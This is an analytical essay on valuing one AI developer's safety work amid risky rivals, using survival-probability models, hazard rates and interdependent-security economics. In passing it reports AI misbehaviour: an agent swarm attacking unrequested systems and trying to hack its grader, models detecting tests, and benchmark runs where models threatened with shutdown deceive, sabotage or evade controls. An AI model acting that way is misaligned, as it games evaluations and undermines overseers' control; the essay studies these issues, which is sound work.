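# How to value one AI developer's safety work when other developers remain dangerous

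## What does it mean to credit a developer's safety work?

A frontier AI developer is a company, laboratory or state project that builds AI systems at or near the limit of what such systems can do. Many of these developers do safety work, which means getting their systems to behave as people intend and limiting the damage when they do not. The worst accidents that researchers worry about would harm far more people than the customers of the developer at fault, so a developer can do excellent work on its own systems and still suffer from a rival's carelessness. If one developer halves the danger from its own systems while four others stay as dangerous as before, the world is safer, but how much safer depends on the other four and on what would have happened without the work.

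Lawmakers and researchers define the frontier differently. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a test based on computing power, under which a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold. The capability test is better for estimating danger because developers can now improve a model after training by giving it more computing power when it answers, and a threshold on training doesn't count that.

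### What the work consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" to mean a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. It describes a small experiment in which alignment failed. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned a wrong goal that was consistent with everything in its training.

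Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more serious case from 2026 in an essay calling for slower progress (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

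Work against such failures starts in training, where a developer adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine what a model does. Safety staff can vary the training situations so that "go to the usual place" no longer works, or leave out material that teaches dangerous skills. Testing comes next, and it has become harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now regularly detect when they are being tested. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. Interpretability research tries to get around this problem by examining a model's internal workings directly, but its methods still rely on large simplifications and can mislead.

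Developers take other measures because they expect some faults to get through. They put safeguards around the finished model, such as monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of trouble, or limits on which accounts and machines it can use. They can also hold a model back or slow down the whole programme. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on alignment. Safeguards and delays can lower the chance of disaster, although they do not strictly align a model. Valuing them poses the same problem, so "alignment work" and "safety work" both cover the whole range here.

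### What a probability of catastrophe expresses

Here, a catastrophe means an irreversible global disaster caused by an AI system, such as permanent loss of human control. This is a far higher threshold than the one in California's bill, which defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An estimate of one risk is therefore of little use in estimating the other.

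Nobody can calculate the chance of a global AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. A figure such as 10% expresses a degree of belief. The person giving it expects the event about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one black ball from a bag of ten. The forecast must also specify a time period, since 10% by 2035 is very different from 10% over all time. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts consider human extinction through loss of control plausible and others consider it implausible, and they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Engineers also can't yet give the numerical reliability guarantees for AI systems that are common in mature safety-critical industries.

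A degree of belief can still depend on what people do. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. That is surely right, and any attempt to value safety work assumes it. The value of the work depends on the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Two people can agree that a piece of work halves a developer's risk and still disagree about its value by a factor of fifty, because one started from 1% and the other from 50%.

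Three terms make this precise:

- A developer's own risk is the chance that its systems cause a catastrophe.
- Total risk is the chance that at least one developer's systems cause a catastrophe.
- The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the outcome with the work minus the outcome that would have come about without it. When the outcome is safety, this is the amount by which the work lowers total risk.

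A developer's own risk comes from more than the products it sells. The California bill covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. The same scope makes sense here because a thief could steal a model before its release, and a company could lose control of one that it runs only internally. If an outsider downloads a published model and removes its safeguards, the simplest convention is to assign the resulting danger to the developer that trained the model.

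A single irreversible disaster is enough, so total risk is the chance that at least one developer causes one. If some other developer were certain to cause one, total risk would be 100%, and even the most careful company could not lower it by working on its own models. If no other developer posed any danger, each percentage point the careful company cut from its own risk would lower total risk by one point.

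### Compared with what?

The words "without it" in the definition of counterfactual value are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a fire in any flat in a block would burn down the whole building. An electrician rewires flat A, which cuts the yearly chance of a fire starting there from 3% to 1%. How much safer has the electrician made the building?

If nobody would otherwise have touched flat A, the electrician lowered the building's chance of a fire by about two percentage points a year. If the landlord would have hired someone else a month later, the electrician's contribution is one month of lower danger, or roughly a sixth of a percentage point in all. If the electrician could have spent the same week on flat B, where the work would have cut the yearly chance of a fire from 6% to 1%, then choosing flat A left the building about three points more dangerous than choosing flat B would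 have. All three answers are correct, because each compares the same week's work with a different alternative.

The same three comparisons apply to AI developers. Suppose a company's interpretability team discovers that a model has learned to deceive its users, and fixes the fault before release. If nobody had looked, the company would have released the model with the fault. If the team had not existed, though, customers might have complained within weeks, and product engineers might have made the same repair because deceptive products are bad for business. The team's members could also have worked for a more dangerous company, or on laws that bind every company. The right comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, so an estimate usually has to assign probabilities to several alternatives.

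Companies and their critics can also misunderstand each other when they use different comparisons, such as a world without the company's safety research or a world without the company. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea as making AI less dangerous, across the whole industry, than it would have been had Anthropic never existed. That comparison includes the effects of the models Anthropic sells and the pressure it puts on competitors to keep up, as well as its safety research. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Someone could accept that Anthropic's safety research lowers total risk, with the rest of the company held fixed, and still think that the company as a whole raises it. Much of the dispute over whether a careful developer should stop building frontier systems, even if others continue, depends on this larger comparison.

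### Safer, well spent, or praiseworthy

People who ask what a developer's safety work is worth may be asking how much safer the work made the world, whether the money and talent could have done more good elsewhere, or how much praise the developer deserves.

Safety work can reduce risk and still be a poor use of effort. An electrician who rewires flat A when flat B is in worse condition makes the building safer than it would have been with no work at all, but still uses the time badly. Whether the work deserves praise is a separate question, which depends on the developer's motive, what it gave up to do the work, what the people involved could have known at the time, and who created the danger. If a company reduces the risk it poses from 10% to 5%, it has halved a hazard it created, and many people would feel that gratitude is too warm a response, even if the five-point reduction matters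 enormously.

What follows is mainly about how much safer the world became, because the other two questions depend on the answer. Praise comes up again where several developers contribute to one result and someone has to divide the credit. Game theorists have a standard tool for this, the Shapley value. Whether the money could have done more good elsewhere matters here only where it bears on what would have happened otherwise.

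### Who the other developers are

At the end of 2026, a few American companies lead AI development, with Chinese laboratories some months behind. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies that signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Several Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. The strongest open-weight model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to match its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap looks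 small in benchmark points. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points at its October launch, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Both comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have not released, so the true gap may be larger. Even so, a gap of a few months means that dangerous developers soon match the capabilities a careful leader reaches.

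### Why one safety team cannot fix another company's model

A safety team does much of its work by changing how a model is made. To do the same for a competitor's model, it would need the competitor's training data and code, access to the weights during training, and the authority to change or stop the run. Competitors have strong reasons to refuse. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers usually limit what they disclose about their training data, partly to protect intellectual property and partly for security, and that much of what they know about safety problems during development also stays private. The California bill allows for this secrecy by letting developers redact trade secrets in the safety documents they publish. It also requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Rebuilding a rival's model to study it would be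 impractical because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Published weights give outsiders only partial access. Anthropic's researchers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, examine it and retrain their own copy to be safer, but this would not change other copies or Moonshot's next training run. Outside evaluators can get more access. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access like an employee's, including to its training processes, and the company has begun working with such evaluators. However, their task is to check that Anthropic keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They do not run the training, and a competitor's safety staff would be very unlikely to get the same access.

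The view that a developer's safety work lowers one risk among several and leaves the rest unchanged rests on two questionable assumptions. It seems natural because a developer's direct control over catastrophe is mostly limited to its own systems.

One assumption is that the developers' risks are independent, so a disaster or narrow escape at one company wouldn't change our estimate of the risk at another. In the block of flats, this assumption fails if the builder put the same faulty cable in every wall. Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Amodei writes that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Neither observation shows how strongly the risks are connected, but together they make complete independence hard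 to believe.

The other assumption, which Amodei rejects, is that one developer's safety work doesn't change the risks from other developers. He argues that other companies can adopt safety methods once they are public, and that they copy responsible practices when they see those practices attracting job candidates. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is suggestive, but it is largely his own experience of recruiting, and he has a stake in the answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may also lose market share to less cautious competitors, which could give those competitors more influence. If either effect is large, most of the good or harm from a developer's safety work will come through its effect on other companies.

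## How much is one developer's safety worth if the other risks stay as they are?

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are building advanced AI, and nothing A does makes B or C more or less dangerous. Amodei and others give good reasons to doubt this, but the assumption makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It also gives a baseline for judging how much A's influence on its rivals adds to or subtracts from the value of A's safety work.

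Let a, b and c be the three developers' own risks over the next ten years. The world gets through the decade only if A causes no catastrophe, B causes none and C causes none. If the three risks are independent, the chance of that is the product of the three separate chances:

survival = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

This is the product model, and "survival" in it means only that no AI system causes a catastrophe during the period.

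Suppose A's and B's own risks are 20% each, and C's is 30%. The chance of survival is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 44.8%. If A's safety team halves A's own risk to 10%, the chance of survival rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. Total risk falls by only 5.6 percentage points, although A has cut its own risk by 10.

Counting across 1,000 possible futures shows where the other 4.4 points went. A's systems would cause a catastrophe in 200 of them without the safety work and in 100 with it, so the work prevents A from causing a catastrophe in 100 futures. B and C also stay safe in 56 of those, and the world survives, but in the other 44 B or C causes a catastrophe anyway.

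In general, if the work cuts A's own risk by an amount d, survival rises by

d(1 − b)(1 − c)

A's starting risk does not appear in this expression. Cutting A's risk from 20% to 10% lowers the total chance of catastrophe by 5.6 percentage points, and cutting it from 10% to zero lowers the total by another 5.6. The world would then still face a 44% chance of catastrophe from B and C.

### How the others' risks change the value of A's work

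The same halving of A's risk, from 20% to 10%, has very different effects depending on the company A keeps:

| B's own risk | C's own risk | Survival without A's work | Survival with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 78.4% | 88.2% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 15% | 61.2% | 68.9% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 30% | 44.8% | 50.4% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.1 |

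If B and C also halve their own risks, the same work by A becomes more than a third more valuable. In this model, a careful developer's work on its own systems matters least when its rivals are reckless, although people sometimes argue the opposite.

The discount almost disappears when every risk is small. If the three developers' own risks were 2%, 2% and 3%, and A halved its risk from 2% to 1%, survival would rise by 0.95 of a percentage point, so A's safety work would keep 95% of its benefit. Someone who thinks each developer's risk is a few per cent can therefore add up the reductions instead of multiplying the survival probabilities.

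The philosopher Adam Elga and a commenter went through the algebra for two risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good effectively. If the risks are r₁ and r₂, and a programme of work cuts them by d₁ and d₂, survival rises by

d₁(1 − r₂) + d₂(1 − r₁) + d₁d₂

When neither risk exceeds 10%, the two brackets are close to 1. If the cuts are small, the last term is negligible, which leaves roughly d₁ + d₂. Elga agreed, and noted that Toby Ord had already made the point about small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020).

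When risks are large, a funder or government choosing which developer to make safer has to account for the multiplication. Cutting C's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 of a point, while cutting A's by the same amount raises it by 0.56. Each point of risk reduction therefore does the most good at the most dangerous developer, by about 14% in this case. Elga's examples show how this advantage grows. If one source of danger has a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe and another has a 99% chance, a small improvement to the first does 10% more good than an equal improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80%, the advantage is about 24%.

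People seem to be bad at this sort of reasoning. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks to human existence. On average, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a better chance of surviving both (3.6%) than raising the 40% to 80% does (3.2%), even though the increase looks much smaller. They suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of a list of separate projects.

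The commenter on the forum objected that such examples assume an absurdly low chance of survival. The objection is fair for human extinction from all causes, since most estimates of that risk are far lower than the examples assume. It is weaker for AI, because some people who work on it put the probability of catastrophe well above 10%, and at those levels the discount is too large to ignore.

Pessimism about AI has two opposite effects on the value of A's work. If every developer is more dangerous than we thought, halving A's risk removes more percentage points from it, but another developer is also more likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. With three developers who each have an independent risk r, halving one developer's risk lowers the total risk by (r/2)(1 − r)². This reduction is 4.1 percentage points when r is 10%, peaks at 7.4 when r is one third, and falls to 1.6 when r is 80%. So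 someone whose worry grows from mild to serious should value A's work more, but less if that worry then grows to near-despair.

### When the danger does not end

A ten-year risk doesn't include catastrophes after year ten. If developers go on building dangerous systems, a hazard describes the danger better. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Suppose the hazards are independent and constant, at 2% a year for A, 2% for B and 3% for C. They add up to 7% a year, so the expected time until a catastrophe is 1/0.07, or 14.3 years.

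The chance of getting through T years is e^(−0.07T), which is 49.7% for ten years. This is a little higher than the 44.8% in the earlier example because a hazard of 2% a year adds up to an 18% risk over a decade, rather than 20%.

If A becomes perfectly safe, the hazard falls to 5% a year and the expected time to catastrophe rises by 5.7 years, to 20 years. That gain is well worth having, but the chance of long-run survival stays at zero because the other hazards are fixed for ever. The chance of getting through a century rises from 0.09% to 0.67%, and in both cases the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero over later centuries.

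Demographers do a similar calculation when they work out how much longer people would live if nobody died of cancer. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, a boy born in 2024 has a 25.6% chance of eventually dying of cancer and a girl has a 19.1% chance. Yet eliminating cancer deaths would add only 3.11 years to male life expectancy and 2.68 to female. For men, whose life expectancy that year was 81.09 years, that is a gain of less than 4%. In the ministry's 2025 figures, the gains are slightly smaller, at 3.07 and 2.66 years.

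The American results are similar. *United States Life Tables Eliminating Certain Causes of Death, 1999–2001* (2013) covers 33 causes. In these tables, a newborn has a 22% chance of dying of cancer, and eliminating cancer would add a little more than three years to life expectancy. Heart disease accounted for 31% of deaths, and eliminating it would add almost four years.

The gains are small because a person who escapes cancer still dies of something else, often fairly soon. They are also averages over everybody, including the majority who would never have died of cancer, so the people a cure would save gain much more. Dividing Japanese men's average gain of 3.11 years by the 25.6% who would otherwise die of cancer gives about 12 extra years for each man saved. Philipson, Zhang and colleagues estimate in *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (2026) that ending cancer deaths in the United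 States for 35 years would avert 30.7 million deaths and save 380 million years of life, or about 12 years per death averted.

Removing A's hazard lengthened the expected time by 40%, so the AI example looks much more favourable than the cure for cancer. The difference comes from assuming that hazards stay constant. If death rates were the same at every age, removing a cause of 25.6% of deaths would lengthen life by about a third, or nearly 28 years for Japanese men. The real gain is about three years because cancer mostly kills old people, who also face high and rising death rates from everything else.

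This matters for AI because developers' hazards probably won't stay constant either. Suppose B and C together pose a hazard of 5% a year for ten years, then build far more capable systems that raise it to 50%. Making A perfectly safe now extends the expected time from 8.1 years to 9.1, a gain of about eleven months instead of 5.7 years. If B and C became safer with time, A's work would add more than 5.7 years. Anyone who estimates the value of A's work from today's hazards alone assumes that B and C will stay about as dangerous as they are now.

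The Japanese tables also show that eliminating several causes of death together adds more years than the sum of eliminating each alone. Eliminating cancer, heart disease and stroke separately would add 3.11, 1.37 and 0.64 years to male life expectancy, a total of 5.12. Eliminating all three together would add 5.90, because a man who escapes cancer would no longer die of heart disease instead. The same pattern holds for the three developers. Removing A's own risk of 20% raises ten-year survival by 11.2 points, and so does removing B's. Removing both raises it by 25.2 points, 2.8 more than the sum.

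### What a postponed catastrophe is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), asks how much it is worth to reduce the risk of human extinction when the danger keeps coming back. His starting point is a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all the centuries humanity might live to see gives

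V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks alone. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything after it, which simplifies to v/r. The work raises the chance of survival by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half of one century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The cut from 20% removes ten times as many percentage points, but survival is worth a tenth as much because the later risks are also ten times as high.

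This result is surprising because people who think the risk is high usually think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. In the simple model, work on this century's risk can never be worth more than one century. The pessimist's case for the work is even weaker if we measure the work in percentage points, because a one-point cut is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

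Thorstad also considers work that cuts the risk by the same fraction in every century. Its value is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

which can be large, although less so than one might expect. With a risk of 20%, a permanent cut of one tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. The formula works for years as well as for centuries, and so it covers the case in which A becomes permanently safe. A's share of the hazard is two sevenths, so f/(1 − f) is 0.4, and 0.4 times 14.3 years is the 5.7 years found above. If A removed its hazard for a single year and then went back to its old ways, the gain would be a little over three months.

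Thorstad also considers the possibility that later centuries are worth more than this one, with more people living better lives. Suppose the risk is 20% per century. If each century's value grows in proportion to how far off it is, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of the distance, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even these larger values are hardly astronomical, because the high risk makes humanity unlikely to reach the most valuable centuries.

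A much stronger reply is that the danger may be temporary, and Thorstad's own calculations support it. With a risk of 20% a century, a 10% cut in that risk is worth a tenth of a century if the danger lasts for ever. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries, or 160 centuries if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity is very unlikely to survive until the safe period.

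Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on improving the odds, since 64% of people in that position would survive even without help. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

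The three developers fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how long they stay dangerous. The hazards below are again 2%, 2% and 3% a year, but they now drop to zero at the end of the period:

| Length of the dangerous period | Survival with A dangerous | Survival with A safe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 70.5% | 77.9% | 7.4 |
| 10 years | 49.7% | 60.7% | 11.0 |
| 20 years | 24.7% | 36.8% | 12.1 |
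| 50 years | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.2 |
| 100 years | 0.09% | 0.67% | 0.6 |

If the danger from AI ends after ten years, making A safe raises humanity's chance of surviving to that point from 49.7% to 60.7%. Suppose humanity then faces a risk of 0.1% a century from all causes. By Thorstad's formula, that future is worth 999 centuries, so the 11-point better chance of reaching it is worth about 110 centuries. If the danger never ends, the same work is worth only 5.7 years, because there is no future free of the threat from AI to reach.

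The length of the dangerous period matters at least as much as A's share of the danger. Ending the period after about seven years instead of ten would raise the chance of survival as much as making A perfectly safe for all ten, because an earlier end removes B's and C's hazards as well as A's. Work that helps end the period sooner could therefore be worth more than work that only makes A safe.

Thorstad doubts that humanity will soon enter a period of very low risk. He argues that if new technology made the present dangerous, even more powerful technology could make the future worse. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best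 arguments available, but objects that consumption is not the main source of risks such as rogue AI, and that countries will tend to leave each other to pay for global safety.

These objections apply to existential risk in general. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that matters most here, which is that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. The danger from AI developers could also end less drastically. Researchers might find alignment methods so reliable and cheap that every developer uses them, or governments might agree on a rule that binds all developers and enforce it. None of these outcomes is assured, but people working on AI are trying to bring all of them about within years or decades, so a limited dangerous period is a more reasonable assumption for AI than for technological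 risk as a whole. However, the danger from B and C has to end too. If A solves its own alignment problem and keeps the solution to itself, the world is still in the endless case.

### Why a developer may value its safety work less than the world does

After the attacks of September 2001, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem. Their paper *Interdependent Security* (2002) asks whether an airline will pay to screen its passengers' bags for bombs when other airlines don't. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in itself, but not from bombs in bags transferred from other airlines, which almost no airline screens. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bomb in Malta, airlines transferred it at Frankfurt and London, and it destroyed Pan Am flight 103.

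Their simplest case has two identical airlines. On any trip, an airline that does not screen bags has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. These probabilities are unrealistically high to make the effects easy to see. Losing a plane costs 1,000. Screening costs 185 and catches every bomb in an airline's own bags.

If the other airline screens, an airline without screening faces an expected loss of 200. Screening removes that entire loss, so it is worth paying 185 to screen.

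If neither airline screens, each expects to lose 200 to bombs it loads itself. In the 80% of cases where no such bomb goes off, it still has a 10% chance of losing its plane to a transferred bag, which adds 80 and brings the expected loss to 280. Screening would cut an airline's expected loss to 100, all from transferred bags. The benefit is now 180, less than the cost, so an airline does not screen if the other doesn't. Both airlines might screen or neither might, and in each case an airline has no reason to change its decision on its own.

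If p is the chance of an explosion from the airline's own bags, q is the chance of receiving a bomb from the other airline, and L is the loss, the benefit of screening falls from pL to pL(1 − q). The benefit is smaller by pqL because screening sometimes stops one bomb but another destroys the plane anyway. The missing 4.4 points in the AI example have the same cause.

However many airlines there are, a bomb can destroy only one plane. With n airlines, each unscreened rival passes a bomb to a particular airline with probability q/(n − 1). The chance that none of them does is (1 − q/(n − 1)) raised to the power n − 1, which approaches e^(−q) as the number of airlines grows. In the extreme case where q is 1, an airline's benefit from screening therefore approaches 37% of what it would be if the airline operated alone.

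*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives 63% instead, as does a chapter for the US National Academies (Heal and Kunreuther, in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*). This seems to be a slip, because in their original derivation 63% of L is the expected loss that the other airlines impose, and the benefit of screening is what remains after subtracting it.

Computers on a network are worse off, since a virus that enters through one machine can infect all the rest. Each unprotected machine now threatens every other with probability q, and the benefit of protecting one machine is

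pL(1 − q)^(n − 1)

If q is 10%, ten unprotected neighbours reduce the benefit to 35% of its value in isolation, and fifty reduce it to 0.5%. The benefit approaches zero as the network grows. An AI catastrophe resembles the virus much more than the bomb, because one developer's disaster harms everybody. The formula is the product model with a sum of money attached, where every other developer has the same risk of its own.

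Kunreuther and Heal's calculation, however, covers what an airline gains for itself, which can be much less than everyone gains. If neither airline screens and one starts, it spends 185 to save itself 180, so it ends up 5 worse off. But the other airline's expected loss falls from 280 to 200, so the two together are 75 better off.

An AI developer can face the same mismatch on a far larger scale. Suppose A's owners would pay $10 billion to cut A's own risk by ten percentage points if no other developer existed. With B and C at their original 20% and 30%, the same cut lowers total risk by only 5.6 points, so A's owners should be willing to pay at most $5.6 billion. If the work costs $7 billion, they will refuse. But the $5.6 billion counts only their own stake in the world's survival. Everyone else gets the same 5.6-point reduction, and an irreversible catastrophe would cost eight billion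 people far more than $7 billion. The recklessness of B and C makes A's work less valuable, but its value would have to fall much further before the world should lose interest in it.

If B and C halved their own risks, A's owners would value the same cut at $7.65 billion and would go ahead. Heal and Kunreuther show that one firm is sometimes important enough that its decision to invest leads all the others to invest too. By this arithmetic, the same could happen among AI developers, because each improvement at one makes improvements at the others more valuable. It is unclear whether competition would outweigh so weak an incentive.

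Kunreuther and Heal suggest several ways to close the gap between private and public benefit, including fines, subsidies, regulation and industry associations that refuse to deal with careless members. They also consider liability. If an airline in the example had to pay for the other airline's planes that its bags destroyed, it would screen at any cost up to 300, provided the other airline already screened. Liability is a poor fit for an irreversible global disaster because afterward there may be no court to award damages and no solvent company to pay them. Rules and penalties that apply before the disaster avoid this problem.

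Kunreuther and Heal also describe a case in which protection makes neighbours less safe, where a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to other houses. The same could happen among AI developers when the danger comes from people misusing their models. If A's safeguards stop an attacker who then turns to B's model, A's risk falls but B's rises. The formula d(1 − b)(1 − c) then overstates what A has achieved, because it holds b fixed.

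## Are the developers' risks separate, and does every one of them count?

Multiplying the developers' chances of staying safe makes sense only if their failures are independent. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a 20% risk of failure, and A's safety team eliminates A's risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival rises from 64% to 80%, a gain of 16 percentage points. If the two would always fail together, it stays at 80%, so the work adds nothing. If they would never both fail, it rises from 60% to 80%, a gain of 20 points.

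The differences come from the futures in which both developers would fail. Suppose A's systems would cause a catastrophe in 200 of 1,000 possible futures. A's safety work changes the outcome only in those where B's systems would have stayed safe. There are 160 such futures if the risks are independent, none if B fails in exactly the same futures as A, and 200 if the two never fail in the same future. In general, the gain from A's work is A's risk minus the chance that both would fail.

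The gain can be zero even when A has made its own systems perfectly safe. Suppose both developers use a training method with a hidden flaw that makes very capable systems seize control. A finds the flaw, repairs its own system and tells nobody. In every future where the flaw would have caused a catastrophe through A, it still causes one through B. If A shared the repair and B used it, the chance of survival would rise from 80% to 100%. So the more the developers' failures overlap, the less A gains by fixing only its own systems, and the more the world gains if others copy the fix.

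When the developers' risks partly overlap, the value of A's safety work depends on which of A's failures it prevents. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible futures, both developers would fail in 100, and each would fail alone in another 100. A could halve its own risk by preventing its failures in the shared 100, but B would still fail in those futures, so the chance of at least one failure would stay at 30%. If A instead prevented the failures that only it would have, that chance would fall to 20%. Protecting A's weights from thieves probably prevents failures in futures where B would not have failed, while privately fixing a flaw in a standard training method mostly prevents failures in futures where B would fail anyway.

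### Why developers might fail together or separately

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar designs, and correct the models with similar kinds of feedback. A flaw in any of these could appear in all their models at once. Alignment may also be too hard to solve in time, in which case careful developers would fail along with careless ones.

Developers differ in how long they test a model, how well they guard its weights, and how much freedom they give it after release. There is no particular reason to expect a theft or a rushed launch at one company to coincide with a disaster at another.

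Even developers with nothing in common can have dependent risks, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose each developer has a 65% risk if alignment is very hard, which has a one in four chance of being true, and a 5% risk otherwise. Each developer's overall risk is then 20%, as before. Even if their failures are independent once we know the difficulty, removing A's risk raises survival by only 9.25 points instead of 16, because about four fifths of A's failures occur when alignment is hard, and B will probably fail then too. A forecaster who is unsure about the difficulty should calculate survival separately for the hard and easy cases and average the results, weighting each by its probability.

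### Do different companies' models fail in the same way?

With no AI catastrophes to study, researchers can only look for overlap in smaller failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

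*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, similarly reports that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. This weakens the case for the product model, because the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe are those with the most capable systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

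Some of this agreement may only mean that certain questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. However, the method can mistake a blind spot that all the models share for a hard question. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked unrelated, but a correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right.

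Whether developers share a blind spot or face a problem that is hard for everyone matters less for valuing A's safety work than for deciding what to do next. If B fails, A's private fix is equally useless in both cases. But trying different methods could remove a shared blind spot, while it might not help with a problem that defeats every known method.

Exam mistakes are also a poor stand-in for misaligned behaviour, which seems to vary much more. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested ten models from five developers in 35 simulated office jobs. While doing routine tasks, each model faced a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to deceive people, sabotage work or evade controls. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1%, and no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova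 and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine providers in 904 scenarios and found pass rates from 43% to 90%. But every model family was weak against deliberate attempts to trick it, so failures caused by attackers may overlap more than those arising from a model's own tendencies.

Models with similar failure rates can also fail in different ways. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 both failed more than 85% of the time, but Gemini tended to get around restrictions in several steps, while DeepSeek-R1 broke them directly.

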